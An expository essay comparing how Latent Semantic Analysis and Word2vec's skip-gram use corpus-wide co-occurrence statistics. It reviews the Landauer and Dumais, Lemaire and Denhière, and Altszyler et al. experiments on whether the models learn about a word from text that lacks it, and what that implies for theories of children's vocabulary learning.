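# Whether Word2vec and LSA use corpus-wide word statistics differently, and what follows for them as models of human word knowledge

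## How LSA and Word2vec turn text into word vectors

Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) and Word2vec use a large collection of text, called a corpus, to give each word a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. LSA began around 1990 as a tool for document search, and Google released Word2vec in 2013. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, names these two as the prominent algorithms of their kind and describes the wider approach as a proposed theory of how people learn, store and process word meaning.

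Researchers disagree about how LSA and Word2vec use the statistics of a whole corpus. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, argued that most of what LSA learns about a word comes from passages that don't contain it, and that schoolchildren may learn words in a similar way. Altszyler, Sigman and Fernández Slezak (2017), in *Corpus specificity in LSA and Word2vec*, concluded nearly the opposite about the algorithms, that Word2vec learns in this indirect way and LSA does not. Other researchers hold that both methods compress much the same word counts, which would make so large a difference hard to explain. The disagreement is partly about wording, but that is hard to see without knowing what the two algorithms do.

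### Meaning from neighbouring words

Both methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed it in the 1950s. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has never seen the word finds it sauteed with garlic, then over rice, then in a salty sauce. The reader has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, and so will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green (it is, and is also called water spinach). According to Boleda, people use words in similar contexts because the words have similar meanings, so one can infer the meanings from the contexts.

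Working back takes a measure of how alike two words' contexts are. Here are some counts that Jurafsky and Martin took from Wikipedia, showing how often three words occur near *pie*, *data* and *computer*:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Treat each row as an arrow in a space with three axes. The cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

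cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction, the dot product, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Without that division, frequent words would look similar to many others just because their counts are large. The cosine of *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and that of *cherry* and *information* is 0.018. Cosine measures only the proportions among a word's counts, and these are nearly the same for *digital* and *information*, even though the counts for *information* are about twice as large. Raw counts cannot be negative, so these cosines run from 0 to 1. LSA and Word2vec vectors can also have negative entries, so their cosines can go down to −1.

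### LSA: weight the counts, then compress them

LSA was developed to solve a problem in document search. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, pointed out that a person who types "look-up" may want a document that uses "access" or "retrieval" instead. They treated the words in a document as an unreliable sample of the words that could have been there, and used patterns in the rest of the data to correct it. For example, if "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and 95 documents contain both, then the absence of "retrieval" from the other five documents with "access" looks like an accident of word choice, and a search for "retrieval" should return them anyway.

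LSA begins with a table in which each row stands for a word, each column stands for a document or paragraph, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that passage. The table does not record word order within a passage. Landauer and Dumais built theirs from 4.6 million words of an encyclopedia for young students. It had 60,768 rows and 30,473 columns, and the average passage was 151 words long.

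Log-entropy weighting comes next. Landauer and Dumais replaced each count with

ln(1 + count) / H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the word's occurrences that falls in a given passage, and the sum runs over all passages. The logarithm reduces the effect of repetition, so the first occurrence of a word in a passage adds 0.69 and the second adds only 0.41. H is the word's entropy, which is large when the word is spread evenly over many passages and is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them is about. If a word occurs once in each of two passages, its entropy is 0.69 and its cells for those passages are 1.0. If it occurs once in each of a thousand passages, its entropy is 6.9 and those cells are 0.1. H would be zero for a word found in only one passage, leaving the formula undefined, but Landauer and Dumais kept only words that occur in at least two. They compared the weighting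 to conditioning in animals, where the association depends on how informative a signal is as well as how often it occurs.

The weighted table, call it X, then goes through singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites it exactly as a product of three tables:

X = W S C′

W has a row for each word, C has a row for each passage, and S holds the singular values, which give the weight of each dimension. Truncated SVD keeps the k largest singular values, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies the tables back together. No table with only k dimensions is closer to X in squared error than the result. A word's vector is the k remaining entries of its row in W, though implementations differ in how much they scale these entries by the singular values.

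Landauer and Dumais use a story about three houses to explain how discarding information can improve estimates. Jack estimates the distances between the houses and tells Jill that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 apart. Then he mentions that all three stand on one straight road. The longest distance must therefore equal the sum of the other two, so Jill knows that his estimates contain errors, and she adjusts them together to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Having fewer dimensions forces the estimates to agree with one another. This helps only if the road really is straight, because if it bends, Jill's adjustment makes good estimates worse.

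The choice of k therefore matters a lot, because too low a value erases distinctions between words and too high a value keeps the noise. No theory determines the right value. Deerwester and colleagues chose SVD partly because it leaves k adjustable, and used about 100 dimensions. Landauer, Laham and Foltz, in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, put the usual optimum at around 300. Landauer and Dumais tried a range of values to find which worked best.

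A toy example from Landauer and Dumais shows what the compression does. They took the titles of nine technical memoranda, five on human–computer interaction and four on graph theory, and made a table of 12 words by 9 titles, leaving out the weighting for simplicity. *Human* and *user* never share a title, but both occur with *interface*, *computer*, *system* and *EPS*. Their rows have a correlation of −0.38 in the raw table and 0.94 after truncation to two dimensions. Truncation also changes individual cells. *Trees* does not occur in the title "Graph minors: A survey", but its cell for that title rises from 0 to 0.66 because *graph* and *minors* occur there and *trees* tends to occur with them. The cell for *survey*, which is in the title, drops from 1 to 0.42.

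### Skip-gram: predict the neighbours

Word2vec is a family of small networks that learn word vectors by prediction, without building such a table. The relevant one here is skip-gram, which predicts the words near a given word. Another, continuous bag-of-words, predicts the middle word from the words around it. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram with negative sampling, a training shortcut that has become closely associated with the name Word2vec.

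Word2vec slides a window along the text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text is "lemon, a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch" and the window includes two words on each side of the middle word. When *apricot* is in the middle, the training pairs are *apricot* with *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*. Every word in the vocabulary has two vectors: a target vector, used when the word is in the middle of the window, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbour of the middle word.

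In the basic form of skip-gram, the network assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary at every step, which is impractical when the vocabulary runs to hundreds of thousands or millions of words. Negative sampling swaps this for an easier task, telling real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair the program draws k random "noise" words (this k has nothing to do with the k of LSA), and training pushes up the quantity

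log σ(c · w) + Σ log σ(−n · w)

where w is the target vector of *apricot*, c is the context vector of *jam*, and n runs over the context vectors of the noise words. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as the probability that a pair is real. The first term grows when *apricot* and *jam* have a high dot product. The sum grows when *apricot* and the noise words have low ones.

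Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words were useful for small corpora and that 2 to 5 were enough for large ones. They drew these words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance of being drawn. If two words have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, for example, the rarer one's probability rises to 0.03. They also removed some occurrences of frequent words before training. Each occurrence of a word that makes up a fraction f of the text is removed with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is typically around 0.00001. With that value, a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text loses almost 99 per cent of its occurrences.

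Training starts from random vectors and corrects them a little at a time. If η is the size of the step, then after one real pair and its noise words

w changes by η [(1 − σ(c · w)) c − Σ σ(n · w) n]

c changes by η (1 − σ(c · w)) w

each n changes by −η σ(n · w) w

The target vector of *apricot* moves towards the context vector of *jam* and away from the context vectors of words such as *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, and those context vectors move too. The size of each correction depends on the size of the error, so once the network gives *apricot* and *jam* a probability close to 1, that pair barely changes their vectors. When training ends, researchers usually either keep the target vectors and discard the context vectors, or add each word's two vectors together.

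The target vectors for *apricot* and *peach* become similar because the same context vectors pull on both. No step in these formulas pulls one target vector directly towards another.

A comparison of LSA with skip-gram therefore mixes several differences, some of which have little to do with counting versus predicting. Landauer and Dumais counted words over whole passages, while Altszyler and colleagues gave skip-gram a window of 15. Window size alone changes which words come out as similar. Jurafsky and Martin cite a skip-gram study in which the nearest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools when the window was two words each way, and Harry Potter words such as *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it was five. Skip-gram also uses random starting vectors and random noise words, so two runs on the same corpus can give different vectors. When the two methods disagree on a test, the unit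 of context or chance may account for some of the gap.

### Chains of co-occurrence

Two words can be connected in a corpus without ever appearing together. Two words are directly linked if they appear in the same passage (for LSA) or the same window (for skip-gram). The order of co-occurrence of two words is the number of links in the shortest chain that joins them.

*Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity* (Lemaire and Denhière, 2008) illustrates orders of co-occurrence with the words *microprocessor*, *computer*, *science* and *quantum*. In the example, each word appears with the next one in the list, and no other pair appears together. *Microprocessor* and *computer* are then first-order co-occurrents. *Microprocessor* and *science* are second-order, because both appear with *computer*, and *microprocessor* and *quantum* are third-order.

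A chain of co-occurring words can let one word affect another, but the effect may make the two words more similar or less. In the nine titles, *human* appears with *computer*, *computer* with *survey*, and *survey* with *minors*. Truncation nevertheless lowered the correlation between *human* and *minors* from −0.29 to −0.83.

Not all authors count orders of co-occurrence in the same way. In *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019) count the overlap between two words' contexts rather than the links between the words. They say two words have "first-order" overlap if they share context words (a chain of two links), and "second-order" overlap if their context words are different but occur in the same contexts (a chain of four). Their example is *Party* and *Government* in a British corpus. *Party* occurs with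 *Communist*, *Government* occurs with *British*, and both adjectives occur with nouns such as *authorities*, which gives the chain Party – Communist – authorities – British – Government.

| Links in the shortest chain | Order of co-occurrence | Term in Schlechtweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | (none) |
| 2 | second | first-order overlap |
| 3 | third | (none) |
| 4 | fourth | second-order overlap |

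Jurafsky and Martin use "second-order" for words with similar neighbours, such as *wrote* and *said*, which agrees with the count of links. Lemaire and Denhière also count links, but in their own simulation they recognised a second-order connection only where at least three words had each appeared with both members of the pair. Before comparing "second-order" findings from different papers, readers should check that the chains are the same length.

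### What "global" can mean

The word "global" causes more confusion than "order". Writers on word vectors often praise one method for using global statistics and fault another for not using them, but they can mean at least three different things by "global".

People who say a method uses corpus-wide statistics sometimes mean that it trains on totals for the whole corpus rather than on one window at a time. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) draw this contrast in *GloVe*, which introduced a rival method of the same name, short for Global Vectors. They credit LSA with using corpus statistics efficiently, but say that methods like skip-gram "poorly utilize the statistics of the corpus" because they train on separate local windows. The methods do receive their data differently, but the contrast is less clear-cut than it sounds. Skip-gram also needs corpus-wide word frequencies to draw its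 noise words and to drop some occurrences of common words. Pennington and colleagues themselves show that if one sums the basic skip-gram objective over every window and groups identical word pairs, each pair is weighted by its total count. The version with negative sampling is also closely related mathematically to a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts.

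"Global" can also mean that every word's counts affect every word's vector. Landauer and Dumais claim that with truncated SVD, changing any one cell of the table can, and usually does, change every number in every word vector. Landauer and colleagues mean the same thing when they describe local co-occurrences "being forced into a global representation of lower dimensionality". A method can train on corpus totals without having this property. In a plain table of counts, for example, every cell is a corpus total, but the row for *apricot* stays the same however often *science* and *quantum* appear together. Skip-gram never adds up corpus totals, but it could in principle have the property. Each training step changes only one target vector and a few context vectors, but those context vectors affect later updates to other words' vectors, so the effect can spread. How far it spreads in practice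 can't be determined from the formulas alone.

In the remaining sense, which matters most for psychology, a method is global if it can learn about a word from text that lacks that word. Altszyler and colleagues, following Landauer and Dumais, call this indirect learning, and call learning about a word from texts that contain it direct learning. Chains of co-occurrence could produce indirect learning. In the chain between *microprocessor* and *quantum*, the first and last links must come from text that contains one of those two words. A paragraph that contains neither can supply only a middle link, such as the one between *computer* and *science*, and only a chain of three or more links has a middle link. This is why Altszyler and colleagues connect the indirect learning in Landauer and Dumais's 1997 paper with third-order and higher co-occurrence. Indirect learning could also happen without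 long chains, because any added paragraph changes the frequencies of the words in it, which changes the entropy weights in LSA or the choice of noise words in skip-gram.

If every document can affect a word's vector, irrelevant documents can make it worse. Whether text without the word improves the vector depends on the text, the test and, in LSA, the number of dimensions. It follows from the algebra that any cell can affect any vector, but only an experiment can show whether the effect is an improvement.

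The disputes often shift from one of these senses to another. Landauer and Dumais go from the remark about cells to the conclusion that the compressed vectors contain "indirect inferential information", which is a step from influence to something that sounds like knowledge. Altszyler and colleagues suggest that LSA may not be making efficient use of "higher-order co-occurrences and global relations", whereas Word2vec does. This is compatible with the complaint in Pennington and colleagues that skip-gram is the wasteful method, because that complaint is about training on totals, while Altszyler and colleagues are discussing gains from out-of-domain documents, those that contain none of the words in the test. But the phrase "global relations" is stronger than an experiment with such documents can support. Deleting them and scoring the vectors again measures whether the documents helped. Every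 cell in LSA's table could still affect every vector even if LSA got nothing useful from any of those documents.

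## The case that LSA learns about words from text that lacks them

### The missing words

Landauer and Dumais began by asking how schoolchildren learn so many words. Estimates of an American's vocabulary at the end of high school range from 40,000 to 100,000 words, and children in the later school years seem to gain 10 to 15 words a day. Landauer and Dumais argued that most of these must come from reading. Speech uses less than a quarter as many different words as print, and children hear the spoken words so often that they know almost all of them by the middle of primary school. Vocabulary lessons add at most 100 words a year.

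Yet children do not seem to learn enough from what they read. A child of ten or eleven reads for about 21 minutes a day, or some 50 paragraphs of 70 words. In studies that tested children before and after they read passages from schoolbooks, they went from wrong to right on about one word for every 20 paragraphs. At that rate, 50 paragraphs yield 2.5 words a day, a quarter of the low estimate. Other experimenters tried to speed up learning by writing paragraphs around difficult words, but achieved less than half the natural rate.

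Landauer and Dumais proposed that children learn the missing words from passages that do not contain them. Each paragraph would slightly improve a child's knowledge of thousands of words that do not appear in it. The experiments would not have detected this, because they tested only the words in the passage.

The size of the gap depends on several rough estimates, including how much children read and what counts as a word. Landauer and Dumais also accept that gradual learning may explain part of it. Reading a word once may slightly raise a child's chance of answering correctly without changing a wrong answer to a right one. The studies usually followed only the words that a child had first got wrong, so they would miss small gains on the rest. Landauer and Dumais think gradual learning happens alongside indirect learning, but the more learning the tests missed among the words that children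 did read, the less of the gap is left for indirect learning to explain.

The figures for children cannot show how much of the gap comes from indirect learning. Landauer and Dumais used LSA to estimate this because they needed a learner whose reading they could control.

### Why fewer dimensions should help

In the story of the three houses, Jill's corrections worked because the road was straight. Landauer and Dumais needed a reason to think that language has a similarly simple underlying structure. They suggested that a speaker's word meanings lie in a space with a limited number of dimensions, and that speakers tend to use words that are near one another in it. A listener observes only which words turn up together, and those observations are noisy. *Gears* and *brakes* may have a count of zero because a writer is usually discussing one or the other, and *semantic* and *carburetor* may have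 the same count because they are unrelated.

A listener can use the rest of the text to distinguish the two zeros, since *gears* and *brakes* both occur with *cars*, whereas nothing similar connects *semantic* with *carburetor*. A listener who fits all the observations at once into a space with about as many dimensions as the speaker's should therefore place *gears* near *brakes*. With too many dimensions, the listener can reproduce every accidental zero and has no reason to correct any.

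This is a conjecture about where text comes from, but it has some mathematical support. Papadimitriou, Raghavan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LSA recovers the underlying semantics of a corpus. Ando and Lee, in *Iterative Residual Rescaling*, linked LSA's performance to how evenly the documents are spread over topics. This link matters for Landauer and Dumais's simulation because each passage came from a separate encyclopedia article. They conceded that such varied passages might sort words by meaning better than children's ordinary reading does.

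They trained LSA on the 30,473 encyclopedia passages and gave it the TOEFL synonym test, 80 questions from an English examination. Each question has a stem word and four possible synonyms. LSA chose the one whose vector had the highest cosine with the stem's. It scored 64.4 per cent, and a large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent. The wrong answers that applicants chose more often also tended to have higher cosines with the stem (a correlation of 0.44).

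The number of dimensions made a large difference. These scores are corrected for guessing, so that blind choice among four answers earns zero:

| Dimensions | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| around 300 | 45–53% |
| 30,473 (no compression) | 16% |

Landauer and Dumais chose 300 dimensions by looking at scores on this same test, so the best score is partly due to luck. They also could not explain a dip in scores at 200 dimensions. The overall pattern is much harder to explain by chance. They left out the peak, fitted separate curves to the scores on either side of it, and found a clear rise followed by a clear fall.

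So compression roughly tripled the score, but the curve doesn't show how much of that gain came from indirect learning, that is, from passages that contain neither of the words being compared. In the uncompressed table, two words have a cosine above zero only if they share a passage, and synonyms often don't. Lemaire and Denhière found 131 uses of *internet* and 94 of *web* in a year of the French newspaper *Le Monde*, but no paragraph that contained both. Compression can make such words similar because both occur with some third word, but the passages that link them to it each contain *internet* or *web*.

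A good TOEFL score doesn't require indirect learning either. Lemaire and Denhière cite a method by Peter Turney that got 73.75 per cent using only direct co-occurrence, counted across the whole web. Landauer and Dumais claimed that LSA does well on about as much text as a child might read. Turney's result doesn't contradict that, because his method used far more text than any child could read.

### Varying the two kinds of text separately

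To measure indirect learning, Landauer and Dumais needed to vary how many of LSA's training passages contained a word while keeping the rest of the text the same, and then vary the rest of the text while keeping that number the same. They replaced a stem with a nonsense word in some of the passages where the stem occurred. The nonsense word then appeared in natural contexts, but only in as many passages as they chose. In the test, they replaced the stem with the nonsense word.

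They aimed for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 passages per nonsense word, but some stems were too rare, so the averages were 2.0, 3.8, 7.4, 12.8 and 22.2. Separately, they varied the total corpus size in seven steps from 2,500 passages to the full 30,473. They always computed the answer words' vectors from the full corpus, so that only knowledge of the stem would vary.

Counting right answers was too coarse for this experiment, so they used a score z:

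z = (cosine of stem and right answer − average cosine of stem and wrong answers) / (standard deviation of the cosines with the wrong answers)

A stem does not score higher on this measure if its similarity to all four answers rises equally. To convert z into a chance of answering correctly, they compared it with 0.85, roughly the expected maximum of three random draws from a normal distribution. A z of 0.85 corresponds to a one-half chance of answering correctly.

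Both kinds of text raised z. With T as the total number of passages and S as the number containing the stem, this formula fitted the results closely (a correlation of 0.98):

z = a (log bT)(log cS), with a = 0.128, b = 0.076 and c = 31.91

The logarithms are to base 10, which is the base that reproduces the scores they report. At the corners of the range that they tested, the formula gives:

| | 2,500 passages in all | 30,473 passages in all |
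|---|---|---|
| Word in 2 passages | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Word in 22 passages | 0.83 | 1.23 |

For a word that appears in only two passages, increasing the amount of other text about twelvefold raises z by nearly half. This is the paper's best evidence for indirect learning, because the added passages don't contain the stem or, except by design, any new information about the answers. However, the result is for LSA at around 300 dimensions, and the gain might not be as large if one chose the best number of dimensions for each corpus size.

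The formula multiplies its two terms, so each kind of text makes the other more useful. Landauer and Dumais illustrated this with a novice who has read almost nothing and an expert who has read three hours a day for ten years. When each first meets a word, the novice's chance of getting it right rises by 0.14 and the expert's by 0.56. They warned against taking these numbers seriously, since both readers lie far outside the range they had tested.

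### What one more passage adds

The paper is best known for its claim that about three quarters of LSA's word knowledge is indirect. Landauer and Dumais obtained that figure by applying the formula to an imaginary schoolchild, not directly from the experiment.

Suppose the child has read 25,000 passages, 10 of which contained a certain word. Then

z = 0.128 × log(0.076 × 25,000) × log(31.91 × 10) = 0.128 × 3.279 × 2.504 = 1.051

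If the next passage contains the word, S goes from 10 to 11 and z rises by about 0.017. If it doesn't, T goes from 25,000 to 25,001 and z rises by about 0.0000056. A passage with the word therefore raises z about 3,100 times as much as a passage without it.

But about 2,500 passages lack the word for every one that has it, and 2,500 of the small gains add up to 0.014. So for this word, the two kinds of reading contribute similar amounts over time.

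Landauer and Dumais wanted to calculate the gain over the whole vocabulary. They had no suitable body of children's reading to train on, but they did have word frequencies from a 5-million-word corpus of such reading, which contained 68,000 different words. They sorted these words into 37 frequency bands, used the formula to work out the gain for a typical word in each band, and added up the results.

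The direct gain was 0.0007 words for each word read, or about 0.05 words for a 70-word paragraph. This matches the studies of children, in which one word per 20 paragraphs went from wrong to right. The indirect gain was 0.15 words per paragraph, which brings the total to 0.20. At 50 paragraphs a day, that gives 10 words a day, the rate that needed explaining.

For the word in the example, a rise of 0.0000056 in z adds about 0.0000022 to the chance of a right answer. If all 68,000 words gained that much, the total would be about the 0.15 words of the indirect estimate. That estimate therefore adds up many tiny gains, none of which anyone measured. The corpora in the experiment differed by thousands of passages, and the gain from a single passage is estimated from the fitted curve. The nonsense words appeared in between 2 and 22 passages on average, whereas the frequency bands range from words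 the child has not yet met to words with more than 37,000 occurrences. A small error in the shape of the curve, repeated over the whole vocabulary, could change the total considerably.

The calculation also mixes two passage lengths. The imaginary child has read 3.8 million words, which makes 25,000 passages of 151 words, the encyclopedia's average length. The next paragraph has only 70 words, but raising T by one counts it as a full passage. If it counts as 70/151 of a passage instead, the indirect gain falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. Treating everything as 70-word paragraphs has nearly the same effect, because the child has then read about 54,000 of them and one more adds less. The total drops to about 0.12 words a paragraph, or 6 a day, and the indirect share from three quarters to a little over half.

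Landauer and Dumais knew that the passage lengths differed. They reran the simulation with passages of about 73 words and got almost the same TOEFL result, with a z of 0.93 instead of 0.89. This shows that LSA works about as well with shorter passages, but not that half as much text should produce as much indirect learning.

Their worked example for words met twice contains a smaller discrepancy. They report that one passage without such a word raises the chance of a right answer by 0.0000071, but the published constants give 0.0000016. On their figure, these words would supply more than half of the total indirect gain, though they make up less than a fifth of the vocabulary. The overall estimate of 0.15 is close to what the formula implies, so the error may be confined to the example, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact estimate.

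Other simplifications probably made LSA learn too little. The program ignored word order and had no access to speech or the things that words refer to. Its corpus included fragments such as "Constantinople: See Istanbul". Landauer and Dumais expected that a child's extra sources of information would strengthen the direct associations between words, and that dimension reduction would then amplify the improvement. They suggested that the brain does something with approximately the same effect as an SVD, without claiming that it computes one.

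I think the experimental result holds up but the "three quarters" figure does not, because it depends on how one counts. Under the conditions they tested, text without a word improved LSA's representation of that word by a useful amount.

### How a chain changes a similarity

The nine titles are a small enough example to check how LSA works. Changing one cell can alter the whole compressed table, which Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998), in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, call "the mathematical sense in which LSA performs inference or induction". We can compare two words by taking the dot product of their rows, which is zero in the original table whenever the words share no title.

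The dot product for *human* and *user* is zero before truncation and 0.94 after truncation to two dimensions. (The correlation between their rows after truncation is also 0.94, by coincidence.) The connection is second-order, because *computer* shares a title with each of them. This is the standard example of LSA's ability to infer, but every title in the chain contains *human* or *user*, so it doesn't show LSA learning from a text that lacks both words.

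*Survey* is a better example. It occurs in one title about computers, "A survey of user opinion of computer system response time", and one about graph theory, "Graph minors: A survey". No other word in the table occurs in both groups, so deleting *survey* from the first title removes the only connection between them. The dot product of *human* and *minors* after truncation then changes from −0.25 to exactly zero, although the altered title contains neither word. The dot products of all other pairs with one word from each group also become zero.

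Kontostathis and Pottenger (2006) proved in *A framework for understanding Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) performance* the general rule behind this, that if two words have a nonzero dot product after truncation, a chain of co-occurrences connects them. LSI is the name for LSA in document search.

One way to see why starts from the table of all the dot products, B = XX′. For a table of counts, the cell of B for two words is above zero exactly when they share a passage. Now multiply B by itself. The cell of B² for *human* and *user* is

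Σ B(human, m) × B(m, user)

where m runs over all the words. It is above zero if some word, such as *computer*, shares a passage with each of them. In the same way, a cell of B³ is above zero only if a chain of at most three links joins the two words, and so on for higher powers.

Truncation acts on the singular values, and one can always find a polynomial that does the same to their squares, leaving the large ones alone and turning the small ones into zero, provided that the cut does not fall between two equal values. For any two different words, the dot product after truncation is therefore the matching cell of

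c₁B + c₂B² + c₃B³ + …

for some constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. If no chain joins the words, their cell is zero in every one of these powers, and the sum is zero too. Hence a nonzero value implies a chain.

The reverse does not hold, because some of the constants are negative and contributions from chains of different lengths can cancel. For example, keeping all nine dimensions changes nothing, so *human* and *user* stay at zero even though *computer* connects them. A chain makes an effect possible, but its existence does not show whether the effect is large or whether it makes the words more or less similar.

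In a large corpus the theorem rules out very little. Unless one removes the commonest words, nearly every word shares a passage with *the*, so a chain of two links joins nearly every pair. What matters in practice is how strong the effects are, and in the nine titles they weaken quickly with distance. Here are the average dot products for all 66 pairs of words:

| Order of co-occurrence | Pairs | Before truncation | After truncation |
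|---|---|---|---|
| first | 30 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| second | 22 | 0 | 0.45 |
| third | 11 | 0 | −0.09 |
| fourth | 3 | 0 | −0.31 |

The third-order values range from about −0.45 to 0.38, so they are not all negligible, but their average is near zero. Negative values are reasonable here because every third-order or fourth-order pair has one word from each topic. We cannot tell from this example how often long chains help in ordinary text, because Deerwester and colleagues, by their own account, chose its titles and words so that two dimensions would work well.

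### Adding one paragraph at a time

Lemaire and Denhière looked for the same effects in real text. They assembled 3.2 million words of French that resembled children's reading, including stories, textbooks, an encyclopedia and writing by children. They picked 28 pairs, each a word and the associate that children most often gave for it, such as *acheter* (buy) and *magasin* (shop).

They ran LSA on the first 2,000 paragraphs, added the next paragraph, ran LSA again, and continued until they had added 11,637. This took three weeks of computing. After every step they recorded how much each pair's cosine had changed and credited the change to the type of paragraph they had just added. For *buy* and *shop*, the cosine rose from −0.07 to 0.51. The averages over the 28 pairs were:

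| Type of paragraph added | Total change in cosine |
|---|---|
| Contains both words | +0.34 |
| Contains only the first word | −0.15 |
| Contains only the second word | −0.19 |
| Contains neither, but has a second-order link | +0.05 |
| Contains neither, all others | +0.09 |
| All paragraphs | +0.13 |

(The entries add up to 0.14 because of rounding.)

Lemaire and Denhière concluded that similarity depends mainly on direct co-occurrence and that higher orders help only slightly. That is right if one compares the gain of 0.34 from direct co-occurrence with the gains of 0.05 and 0.09 from higher orders. But paragraphs with only one of the two words lower similarity by as much as paragraphs with both raise it, so the entire average gain comes from paragraphs that contain neither. On this reading, the simulation supports Landauer and Dumais more than Lemaire and Denhière's conclusion suggests.

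Pairs varied widely around the averages. *Farine* (flour) and *gâteau* (cake) never shared a paragraph, yet their cosine rose by 0.15, almost all of it from paragraphs with neither word. These paragraphs raised the cosine for 20 of the 28 pairs, including by 0.49 for *nuage* (cloud) and *ciel* (sky), but lowered it by 0.14 for *avion* (plane) and *vole* (fly).

Lemaire and Denhière labelled that last type "three-or-more-order co-occurrence", but it includes every paragraph that fitted none of the other types. Because they required three linking words for a second-order connection, paragraphs with weaker second-order links also fell into it. They also assumed that a paragraph with no connection to the pair would leave the pair's cosine unchanged. The figure of 0.09 therefore measures the effect of a varied group of paragraphs that contain neither word, and probably overstates what chains of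 three or more links contribute.

A more serious limitation is that all 28 pairs were words that children associate. If training LSA on those paragraphs raised the cosines of unrelated words just as much, the gain would not show that LSA had learned anything specific about *flour* or *cake*. Landauer and Dumais had guarded against this problem by scoring each right answer against three wrong ones.

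## The case that Word2vec uses the whole corpus and LSA does not

Landauer and Dumais measured indirect learning with LSA set to around 300 dimensions, regardless of corpus size. Altszyler and colleagues suspected that this setting had produced the result. A corpus that covers few topics may need fewer dimensions than one that covers many. If both get 300, LSA keeps too much noise from the narrower corpus, and adding almost any text will seem to help. Altszyler and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison that let the number of dimensions vary with the corpus, and they tested skip-gram the same way.

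They also had doubts about the nonsense words. Replacing a stem with a nonsense word creates unnatural passages, because the surrounding words still fit the stem. LSA may learn more about the stem from these passages than from ordinary text that doesn't contain it.

### Deleting documents instead of replacing words

Altszyler and colleagues left the words alone and deleted whole documents. Their corpus was TASA, a collection of more than 37,000 texts from American school curricula that LSA researchers often use. It came to more than 5 million words after they took out numbers, punctuation and very common words. (They write that Landauer and Dumais had also trained on TASA, but the 1997 synonym simulation used encyclopedia articles, so the two experiments differ in their text as well as their method.)

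They shrank the corpus in two ways. Random deletion could remove any document, as long as every test word still appeared somewhere in the corpus. Out-of-domain deletion could remove only documents that contained none of the test words. Random deletion therefore removes both direct and indirect evidence about a test word, while out-of-domain deletion removes only indirect evidence.

They drew ten subcorpora for each corpus size and type of deletion, 90 in all. They trained both methods on each subcorpus and on the full corpus, with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300 and 500 dimensions. They also trained LSA with 1,000 dimensions, which would have taken too long for skip-gram. At each size they reported the number of dimensions with the best average score. Skip-gram always had a window of 15 and 15 noise words, which had worked best in their earlier tests on TASA.

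One of their two tests measured how well the vectors grouped words into categories such as drinks, tools and clothes. For each word, let a be its average distance from the other words in its category, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. Let b be its average distance from the words in the nearest other category. The word's silhouette coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A word with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 gets 0.33, and a word closer to another category than to its own gets a negative value. The silhouette score is the average of these values over all words.

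The full test has 53 categories of ten words, and very few documents contain none of those 530 words. Altszyler and colleagues needed such documents to delete, so they kept only the ten categories with the rarest words. For the same reason, they cut the other test, the TOEFL synonym test, from 80 questions to the 20 with the rarest words. Each test therefore used about 100 words.

### LSA improves and skip-gram gets worse

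Random deletion lowered the scores of both methods on both tests. Out-of-domain deletion had these effects:

| | LSA | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, best number of dimensions at each size | better | worse |
| Categories, 5 to 20 dimensions | better | worse at almost every setting |
| Categories, 300 or more dimensions | worse | worse at almost every setting |
| TOEFL, best number of dimensions at each size | no significant change | slightly worse, not significant (p = 0.31) |

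LSA grouped the words best with only 20 dimensions and all out-of-domain documents removed. On the full corpus, it did best with 100 dimensions. When the number of dimensions stayed at 100, removing those documents lowered its score by 55 per cent.

That last figure is a little uncertain. In the appendix to the 2017 version, Altszyler and colleagues list 100 dimensions twice, once among the settings where deletion lowers the score (probably a misprint for 1,000) and once among those where it raises the score. The second listing contradicts the 55 per cent loss in their main text. When they presented the experiment again at a workshop on representation learning in July 2018, they kept the 55 per cent but dropped 50 and 100 from the settings where deletion helps. The two versions agree about what happens at 20 dimensions and below, and at 300 and 500.

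### From scores to a claim about learning

Altszyler and colleagues argue that if a method can learn from chains of three or more links, deleting text that supplies the middle links should worsen its performance. Deletion worsened skip-gram's performance, but it did not worsen LSA's once the number of dimensions could change. They conclude that LSA "does not take advantage of indirect learning" and that Word2vec does. They think Landauer and Dumais found otherwise because the number of dimensions was not adjusted in that study.

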